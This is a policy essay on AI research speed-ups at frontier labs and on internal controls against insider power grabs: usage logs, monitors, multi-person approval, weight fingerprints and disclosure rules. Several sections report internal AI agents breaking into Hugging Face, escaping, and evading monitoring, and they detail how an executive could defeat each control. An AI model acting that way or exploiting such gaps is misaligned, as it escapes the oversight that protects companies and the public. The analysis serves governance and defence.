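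Once an AI system matches a top researcher, a company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that this could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on frontier AI. An improvement to the underlying model would reach every copy at once, without retraining each one. But the copies would have to share one company's chips, both to run and to do experiments, so they could speed up progress much less than their number suggests.

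### METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic

Automation figures measure what AI does, but they don't show whether the models are improving faster. The best outside evidence on that is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny describes the design of METR's study. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR compared the period since October 2025 with an earlier one from March 2024 to October 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the published numbers are only part of METR's evidence.

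| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. Someone relying on the index alone could reasonably believe that progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

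METR's overall figure of two also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with the figure. The figure applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's progress may have been slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later change look bigger than it was. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would also exaggerate the change.

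METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay highlighted a third, whose favourite explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted.

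Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's two guesses that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. This speedup came sooner than they had expected and puts Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario their group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025.

This speed-up still comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The runaway loop needs full automation, so METR's doubling does not measure it. Davidson nonetheless treats the result as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

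### Cotra's model of what a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers are getting things done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In this model, a company's AI capability is its training compute multiplied by its compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. The growth rate of capability is therefore the sum of the growth rates of compute and the multipliers. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the multipliers must account for the whole increase in capability growth. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now grow three times as fast for capability growth to double. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.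 Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Finding a new multiplier takes labour, as well as compute for testing ideas. Cotra combines the two inputs with equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. The rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's labour uplift of 4 to 9, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a company's researchers, comes from this calculation. The square root also implies that a cap on AI labour would slow progress by a smaller proportion than it cut the labour.

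Diminishing returns raise the AI uplift needed to keep research moving at double the pace. In the past, the research workforce grew at a fairly constant rate through hiring, which, along with growing compute, made up for ideas becoming harder to find. A company working at double the pace uses up its easy ideas faster but does not hire any faster, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months.

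An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because people in a large team duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra compares such an uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The answer depends heavily on METR's number. The table below uses Cotra's square root, on the assumption that multipliers accounted for half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the speed-up. It leaves out the extra allowance for harder ideas.

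| Overall pace of progress | Growth of compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

All four paces appear among METR's estimates. They correspond to anything from a modest productivity gain to a transformation of research work.

The uplift of 7.8 also depends on the equal weights for labour and compute. Many sceptics think experiment compute is the main constraint on AI research, which would mean a lower weight for labour. If that weight were only one third, a pace of 1.9 would need an uplift of 22, which is hard to believe. These sceptics therefore have little reason to dispute Cotra's method. If they are right about compute, either METR's measurement or the share of it that METR credits to AI is probably too high.

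### What staff reports and code counts can show

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff report. That agreement means very little, because the 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. According to Brinsa, METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

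People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better and Anthropic's staff far more practised, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026, but the trial is still a reason to doubt the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

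METR (2026) also surveyed engineers and researchers about their use of AI, with separate questions on speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, so a survey that covers only speed will give a higher number. Asked the same question about value for three dates, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

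Poor surveys can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

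Records of work avoid some of these problems. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much research might result from eight times as much code.

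If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the same Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how well code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and reading results, and the result barely changed. This is because the eightfold increase in code output already implies some substitution. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would only free up the half of the day spent coding, so researchers could at most double their output of both.

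This reasoning assumes that researchers write code only when it helps their research. Someone who is sure that thinking is the bottleneck could instead conclude from the eightfold figure that people now write a lot of code they don't need. Kwa gives examples from METR of tools that nobody would have built by hand, such as a web tool for drawing a project's dependencies. AI also tends to use more lines for the same function. In METR's trial, the developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it.

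These discounts can lower the estimate considerably. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, real output has risen only about 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely and settles on an uplift of about 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

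An uplift of 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10, and under the assumptions of the last table it would make Anthropic's overall progress only about 1.3 times faster. The two figures differ partly because Kwa used data from the spring, while Cotra's estimate is for the autumn, when staff had stronger models. Kwa also counted only coding. Researchers producing eight times the code would have to do everything else more than twelve times faster to reach an uplift of 10. With twenty times the code, they would still have to do the rest five times faster. It seems more likely that Cotra's figure is too high than that AI already speeds up research judgement that much, though an uplift well above 2.5 is plausible by now.

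### Chips, harder ideas and a late-arriving method

Even if AI makes researchers faster, they still have to share the same chips. Dong describes other obstacles to faster AI research that Chan and colleagues consider. Training a frontier model can take more than three months, no matter how many AI agents are waiting for the result. After 2028, there may not be enough high-quality natural data for training, and it is unclear whether synthetic data can replace it. New chips and data centres take time to build. AI may also improve at finding new ideas too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

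None of this has stopped the current speed-up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is among the parts Anthropic redacted. Kwa estimates that compute is also tripling every year, which alone would multiply effective research input by about 1.6 each year if compute has a weight of 0.45. A chip shortage can therefore slow the loop considerably and still leave progress very fast by historical standards.

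The cost of AI labour is a less familiar limit on this acceleration. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that its researchers at the 90th percentile of use were using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, roughly double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to the company is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks this use could double only a few more times.

Another objection is that something other than AI assistance may have caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. No one credited AI research assistants with that change, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's progress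 sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

This explanation has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's account is also compatible with it, since METR thinks non-AI factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the break occurred. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the pace up since then. METR attributes it to AI, for reasons it can't publish. nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the break well, but if it is right, the gains should level off as Anthropic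 exhausts the new method. The latest internal models show no sign of leveling off yet.

### What the public models would have shown

Sustained acceleration would be much harder to show without Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could support a less alarming explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and progress then continued at its old rate. Including the newer internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

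The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, even though the change from 1.7 to 1.9 looks small. A single jump adds its points once, while a lasting change of slope, from about 15 points a year to 29, adds another 14 points every year. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart in the first few months, because the steeper slope adds only 3.5 extra points in the first quarter and every score has a wide margin of error.

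Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed it, scored only about 1 point above, within the margin of error. A customer who tracked only the models on general sale would have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without AECI or any internal model. Outsiders could therefore see it, but they had much less evidence for judging whether it would last. Internal scores also leave some questions open. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's chart quite well, and suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

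Outsiders also learned all this late. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version of the same report, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic made as much progress in the sixteen weeks between those two dates as it used to make in more than seven months.

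## Logging and access controls inside the company

Anything a company reports to its board or the public about its internal models depends on its usage log, which records who used the models and for what. Engineers keep logs of most software to find faults, but an ordinary fault log would help little against a covert power grab, because it may not show why someone wanted the work done and a senior insider may be able to edit it.

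### What a useful entry contains

Forethought asks companies to log patterns of activity along with the users' roles and duties, because a request that is routine for one employee can be alarming from another. A reviewer would need roughly these entries:

| Entry | What the reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|
| User | Finding the person responsible, even if an AI agent made the request |
| Role and duties | Judging whether the task belongs to that person's job |
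| Task | Comparing the stated purpose with a transcript of the work |
| Model version | Knowing which weights ran, which model they came from and which safeguards were on |
| Compute | Judging whether the amount fits the purpose |
| Approval | Seeing who agreed, and whether they did so before the work began |

Stix and colleagues point out that AI systems, as well as people, can have privileged access to an internal model, so the user named in a log entry may not be a person. Agents also start other agents. If the log names only the last agent in the chain, nobody can tell who started the chain, so every entry has to lead back to a person.

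Reviewers can use the log's compute entry to catch false descriptions. If a job labeled "editing a speech" takes ten thousand chip-hours, a reviewer should ask why, even if the transcript looks innocent. The compute and model version entries together would also show how much of a company's research an unreleased model is doing, which would help reviewers detect hidden acceleration.

### Refusals, monitors and logs

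A model can refuse a request when it arrives, but it usually has only the information in that session. A real-time monitor, often a second AI system, checks the work in progress and can stop it. A log can't stop anything by itself, but it lets someone review many sessions together weeks later.

Suppose an employee asks a model in March for an organisation chart of the defence ministry. In April the employee asks it to look for weaknesses in a messaging program that officials happen to use, and in May to write a speech explaining why an election must be postponed. A journalist, a security engineer and a novelist could each have a good reason to make one of these requests, so there is little reason for the model to refuse any of them or for a monitor to interrupt. Only a reviewer who can see all three requests and knows that the employee works in the finance department would notice anything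 odd.

OpenAI encountered a smaller version of this problem within single sessions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Each step it took could look acceptable even when the full sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused staff access to the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. An earlier OpenAI system checked sessions only after they had ended, so it was closer to log review than to real-time monitoring (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

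Both systems mainly look for AI agents that misbehave. According to Tarre, the earlier one looked for behavior that didn't fit the user's intent or broke the company's security and compliance rules. When the newer monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and can choose to continue. That makes sense for catching a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't guard against a misbehaving user. Catching insiders requires comparing users' requests with their jobs and having someone else decide whether a paused session continues.

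Logs can reveal misuse only after it has started. A weekly review can't prevent a cyberattack that takes an insider an hour. Training a secret loyalty into a model and passing it on to later models would take much longer, which gives reviewers a chance to find it. Forethought therefore recommends logs in addition to refusals and monitors. For hacking work, it recommends that several people, assisted by AI, review the logs. It also calls for strong arguments that nobody can use a model's new hacking abilities to compromise the monitoring system, even while testers are evaluating those abilities for the first time.

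### Controls that could bind a chief executive

A company can restrict a junior engineer by withholding a permission from the engineer's account, but a chief executive can order somebody to grant it. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat here and says that security has to withstand even them. In practice, somebody must be able to refuse the executive's order and keep their job.

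Guardrail-free models, also called helpful-only models, have legitimate uses in testing. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with the hacking filters disabled. Forethought suggests that people should reach such models only through an interface that logs and monitors their use. Users would send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. The same rule can apply to an executive, provided that no single administrator can hand over the weights on request. The company could also avoid training a guardrail-free model.

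Requiring approval from several people closes the gap left by the lone administrator, because the software releases a model or starts a training run only after a set number of named people agree. Forethought also suggests training models to refuse research with both good and bad uses until several people have signed off. A lighter version would let the research go ahead but log it, and a reviewer would later check it against the requester's official duties. Projects that use a lot of compute would need more signatures and a deeper review, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model without guardrails or a model with a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

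At least one approver should answer to someone other than the chief executive, because three approvers who all report to the chief executive may provide little more protection than one. Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Team, which would enforce usage policies through technical monitoring and human review, and an Overseeing Board, which would supervise decisions about internal deployment. Under their proposal, each person's level of access would depend on necessity and possibly on security clearance. A chief executive with no technical need for a guardrail-free model would therefore not get access to one, despite their rank. Whether the two bodies could enforce this against the chief executive depends on who appoints and dismisses their members.

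Separation of duties divides a model's development among teams, so that the people who write the training code don't also run the final tests or control the stored weights. Engineers then can't approve their own work, and an executive who wants to misuse the model has to win over people in each team, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages even after AI can do all of the development. Otherwise, automation would undo the separation, because the same executive could instruct the AI agents at every stage.

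Forethought also recommends that more than one person review all the code used to develop a model. A junior engineer then can't slip in a hidden change alone, and an executive who wants one needs both someone to write it and someone willing to approve it. But AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and people can't read all of it closely. If they rely on an AI model to review it, and that model already has a secret loyalty, the review could be worthless.

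The last control is a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same string. The company takes the fingerprint immediately after training, saves it in several safe places and regularly checks it against the model in use. The check applies equally to everybody, as long as no one person can replace all the saved copies. But a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the weights since training, so it can't reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training.

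### Why routine fine-tuning leaves a hole

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. This routine retraining can weaken a model's refusals, and Forethought says that defending against the misuse of fine-tuning needs more research.

Each of the controls has trouble here:

- Every legitimate fine-tuned copy has a new fingerprint, so a changed fingerprint is no sign of tampering.
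- The code can be the company's standard training script, already reviewed many times, while the harmful part is in the examples.
- Requiring several signatures for every small run would stop a lot of ordinary research, and approvers who sign dozens of forms a day soon stop reading them.

Legitimate and illegitimate uses are also hard to tell apart by purpose. Researchers have to plant secret loyalties in test models to get better at finding them, and evaluators may have to remove a model's refusals. An AI research assistant asked to help can't easily distinguish these people from someone plotting a power grab.

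A company can reduce the risk from fine-tuned copies of a model by controlling what happens to them after training. It could keep each copy behind the same logged interface as the original model, and record the original's fingerprint, the training examples and the copy's fingerprint. Automatic tests could then check whether the copy still refuses the requests that the original refused. An extra signature might be necessary only for copies that fail these tests.

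Compute thresholds help less with the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, which can take very little compute, than with large-scale use of the model afterward. Thousands of guardrail-free copies planning and hacking day and night are much more dangerous than one copy answering one person's questions, and running them takes a lot of chips.

### An executive orders a private copy

Suppose a chief executive tells a research engineer to fine-tune a private copy of the company's newest model so that it carries out any instruction. The executive calls the project "strategic planning", assigns it 2,000 chips for three weeks (about a million chip-hours) and wants nobody else to have access.

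| Control | What it records or blocks | If the executive can edit the log or dismiss the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Records the executive, the engineer, the parent model, the purpose and the million chip-hours | The executive deletes the entry or relabels the project as a safety test |
| Logged interface | Keeps the weights out of the executive's hands and saves transcripts of every session | The executive has the interface's administrator replaced and the transcripts erased |
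| Approval by several people | Holds the job until all the approvers agree | A more obliging person takes the place of anyone who refuses |
| Separation of duties | Requires the training, testing and computing teams to cooperate | The executive puts one loyal manager in charge of all three |
| Review of training code | Shows a second person any code written to remove refusals, though perhaps not the examples | The second person approves it or loses their job |
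| Weight fingerprint | Shows that the copy matches no approved model, so the company's machines won't load it | The executive has the new fingerprint added to the approved list |

If the controls work, the project doesn't start until somebody has explained to at least one person outside it why strategic planning needs a model without refusals. There may be an acceptable reason. If the executive controls the log and the reviewers, all six controls can fail, and the company may be worse off than with no controls, because its records now list the project as a properly approved safety test.

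The log is the easiest part to protect. Each new entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes every later one inconsistent. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards, so the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone the executive can't command, such as a board committee or an outside auditor. The executive could still refuse to log something, but could no longer alter past entries without leaving evidence.

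To protect the reviewer, the board could reserve for itself the right to dismiss them, or require that their reports reach it even after a dismissal. At Anthropic, for instance, the board's safety and risk committee could hold the right to dismiss. Either rule would give directors a source of information the chief executive doesn't control, but it wouldn't help if the directors were loyal to the executive or didn't want to know.

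A determined executive can probably remove most of these controls with enough time. Forethought accepts this but gives two reasons to want them anyway. First, many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not go to great lengths to create one. Second, well-established controls that hardly slow anybody down are difficult to abolish without an awkward explanation. I find the second reason more convincing, because colleagues and directors can notice an order to switch off the log for one project, whereas nobody knows how many potential plotters are opportunists.

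### How internal monitoring performed in 2026

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are the best public test so far of monitoring inside AI companies, although none involved an insider plot.

One of the OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a release test would never have applied to it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

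Gioino reports that, by OpenAI's account, its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. But a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, nearly three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better detection alone would not have fixed that, because the staff also needed clear instructions about when to stop a test and the authority to stop it.

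The Center for AI Safety reports that break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models began as early as April, but the company found them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Enough evidence apparently survived for an investigation months later, but nobody seems to have searched it before then. This supports keeping detailed logs, though they achieve little if nobody reads them.

Records were useful after the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios. Reading that much material requires AI, but Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports. Reviewing a whole company's usage for signs of a slow, careful plot would be harder than reconstructing a known attack.

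*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week test for METR that found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this.

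Monitoring that covers nearly all agent traffic can still miss deliberate misuse by an insider. In March, IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was outside its monitoring and that the company was working to close the gap. A gap that size matters little for catching an agent that misbehaves at random. But at a company with 250,000 agent sessions a day, 0.1% would be 250 unmonitored sessions, and an insider who could choose to work in them would need only a few.

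OpenAI has changed a good deal since July. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes read signals from inside the model, an AI reviewer examines the activity, further AI agents investigate, and people then respond. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. This requirement resembles the approval step in the coups report, but its purpose is to catch dangerous models rather than disloyal executives.

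There is some evidence that such changes work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, its new whole-session monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity. However, OpenAI already knew about these cases and evaluated the results itself. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

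After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put its review under its Safety and Security Committee and asked an outside security company, CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened (OpenAI, 2026). A company would need a similar arrangement in place before it had to investigate its own chief executive, who might otherwise choose the investigators.

### Costs in speed, privacy and legal risk

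Stopping a model that researchers rely on slows their work. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who said that taking the long-running model down came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt people less often.

The wait for approvals would probably be a bigger burden than the work of reviewing them. If a company ran 50 sensitive fine-tuning jobs a day and two people each spent 15 minutes on every job, the reviews would take 25 hours of work, or about three full-time employees. A company with thousands of staff can spare that. But a researcher who tries five small variations, one after another, and waits a day for each approval loses a week. Quick automatic checks for small jobs, with human approval only for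 large or unusual ones, would avoid most of this delay. Forethought also cares about the burden because a leader who wants to remove a control for bad reasons can easily justify it if the control annoys everyone.

Staff privacy is a more awkward problem. OpenAI's monitor scans entire conversations, including the model's reasoning and tool use, but human reviewers see only the interactions that look problematic, according to IT Brief UK. This is a reasonable compromise for judging one session at a time. To find a pattern over several months, however, the company has to keep the sessions, link them to named people and compare them with those people's jobs.

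Such a log could help a power grab. An executive who can read it might find the engineer who asked a model how to contact a regulator, or the manager who drafted a letter of protest to the board. The company would then lose the employees who are now its best check on a plot. The company should record every search of the log and require a second person's approval before anyone reads a named employee's sessions. Executives should have no special right to read them.

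Forethought also warns that some security measures could create legal risk. Courts and regulators can demand records, and a log might show that the company had evidence of misuse and did nothing. Company lawyers may therefore prefer to delete logs quickly. A short retention period would also protect staff privacy. But if a later test found a secret loyalty in an old model, the company would no longer have the training and approval records needed to work out who put it there.

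## Disclosing internal use and checking what is disclosed

A usage log helps outsiders only if the company shares some of it. Disclosure rules must specify what the company reports, to whom and how soon, and a bad choice on one point can undermine the other two. For example, a company could give a regulator a model's complete history a year after switching it off, or tell the public every week that its staff use AI responsibly. Neither disclosure would let anyone act on a power grab or notice that research had sped up.

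### What a company could tell

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed list, which companies could use for public documents or for confidential reports to regulators. It has four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how strong the internal models are, how they relate to the public ones and how much computing power they get.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, and how much of the work people check.
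- **Safety mitigations:** what monitoring and other safeguards the company has, and how hard it has tried to break them.
- **Governance:** who can use the models, which uses the company forbids and what it does when something goes wrong.

Charnock and colleagues don't sort the items by the danger each would expose. The verdicts below are an attempt to do so.

| Item | Would it reveal a power grab? | Would it reveal acceleration? |
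|---|---|---|
| Share of internal inference (the computing work of running models) spent on internally deployed models | Hardly. A small private project barely moves it | Yes, especially if it rises fast |
| Jumps in ability over the public models, for instance in hacking | It shows what plotters could do, not whether anyone is plotting | Yes |
| How long models run without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days | No | Yes |
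| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | It shows how easily someone could plant a secret loyalty | Yes, if the share falls as AI does more of the work |
| Number and seniority of the people with access | Yes, if the company counts every copy | No |
| Forbidden uses | Only if someone knows of a breach | No |
| How often the company reviews its policies | No | No |

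The list is clearly better at exposing acceleration than at exposing a plot. Most of its items are averages or general descriptions. Acceleration changes averages, but a plot may not show up in them because it is an exception that a few people make for themselves.

A company could truthfully report that 3,000 employees have access to its main model and leave out a guardrail-free copy that four people can use, because no reporting item covers such copies. Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies how many internal deployments were active and how long each had run, but gave those questions a lower priority. The count would help expose a covert power grab because it would have to include any private copy. If the company left one out, an employee who knew about it could tell that the published number was wrong.

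The item on inference needs a tighter definition. Charnock and colleagues explain it as a comparison between internally deployed and public models, but their definition of internal deployment also covers a public model that does the company's research. A company whose researchers used only a released model could therefore report nearly 100% or zero, depending on the reading. Charnock and colleagues also want the figure averaged over the month before publication, so a report every three months would leave out two of those months.

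Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything, so they pick four items that offer a lot of benefit for little burden: the behaviour a company monitors for and its planned response, the difference in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. This shortlist is sensible for catching a misbehaving model, but it drops the number of people with access, which is probably the most useful item for power grabs, and the share of inference, which is probably the most useful for acceleration.

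Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a shorter list of three public measures: the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's current figures. Two of the measures bear directly on acceleration, but none would show who controls the strongest model.

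### Who should hear it

Charnock and colleagues suggest a general public report, redacted where necessary, and a fuller confidential one for regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR.

Publication reaches the most people who might object, including scientists outside the industry. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is the main way AI companies learn about each other's safety work, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. However, the public version is also the vaguest, because rivals and hackers can read it too.

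A company's employees also read its public reports, and unlike outsiders, they can compare them with what they see at work. An engineer who only feels uneasy about a project has little to report, but one who has read that nobody at the company can use an unmonitored model, and has just set one up for an executive, can report that the statement is false. This is a reason to publish even dull facts about access.

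Auditors can review far more information than could be made public, but usually only on terms the company sets. Regulators can demand information and punish companies for lying, though they need staff who can understand training logs. They also answer to the current government, which may itself want control of the models. Giving reports to legislators from several parties as well would make it harder for one faction to suppress an alarming finding. Legislators are more likely to leak, so their version would probably have to cover who has access, what the models can do and how fast they are improving, but leave out how the company builds them.

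### How soon they should hear it

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to the system card, the document a company publishes when it releases a model, because a system card covers only work that went into the released model and may never mention research or testing done for other purposes.

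What counts as a significant change is unsettled. One suggestion is to require a new report whenever a change invalidates the company's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough. A large jump in ability would then need a thorough report, while a quarter with little change would need little more than a confirmation. An acknowledged weakness is that the company has to notice the change and disclose it.

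Ninety days between reports is long at the present pace. Anthropic's estimated internal lead is about nine weeks, so a model could be widely used inside the company, help train its successor and go on public sale between two reports. Reports also take time to write. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. If a company reported every 90 days with the same lag, its readers' latest information would always be between 30 and 120 days old.

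### What disclosure costs the company

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure has several drawbacks. Information about computing power, or about which models were built from which, could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Usage details could show rivals where a company relies on AI in its pipeline. A description of the monitors could help a hacker or a misaligned model evade them. Companies might also examine themselves less closely to avoid having anything embarrassing to publish, or might excuse weak practices by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

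Most of the remedies Charnock and colleagues propose come from ordinary auditing. A company can tell auditors and regulators about a new model family first and the public after a short delay. It can publish a summary of its computing figures instead of the raw hours, describe its alignment training openly and send details of its monitors through secure channels. A reviewer can agree to keep embarrassing findings confidential. Benchmark tests are expensive to run, but developers already publish most of the relevant scores at release. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the staff time involved, but they expect most of it to go into the first report, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

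These remedies work well for trade secrets, because outsiders need to know how fast a company is moving but don't need its technical methods. They work badly against racing. If one company reveals that it has shifted much of its computing power to internal research, even in a summary, its rivals may feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures only to regulators, or to outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement. That protects against a race by hiding the acceleration from everyone else, since the public can't be told about a company's lead without its competitors finding out too. Charnock and colleagues consider the danger that disclosure will prompt a race small overall, and companies that already watch each other's products and hire each other's staff may indeed learn little from a report.

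### Anthropic's two risk reports

Anthropic discloses more about its internal use than other companies do, so its record is a fair test of what voluntary disclosure can achieve.

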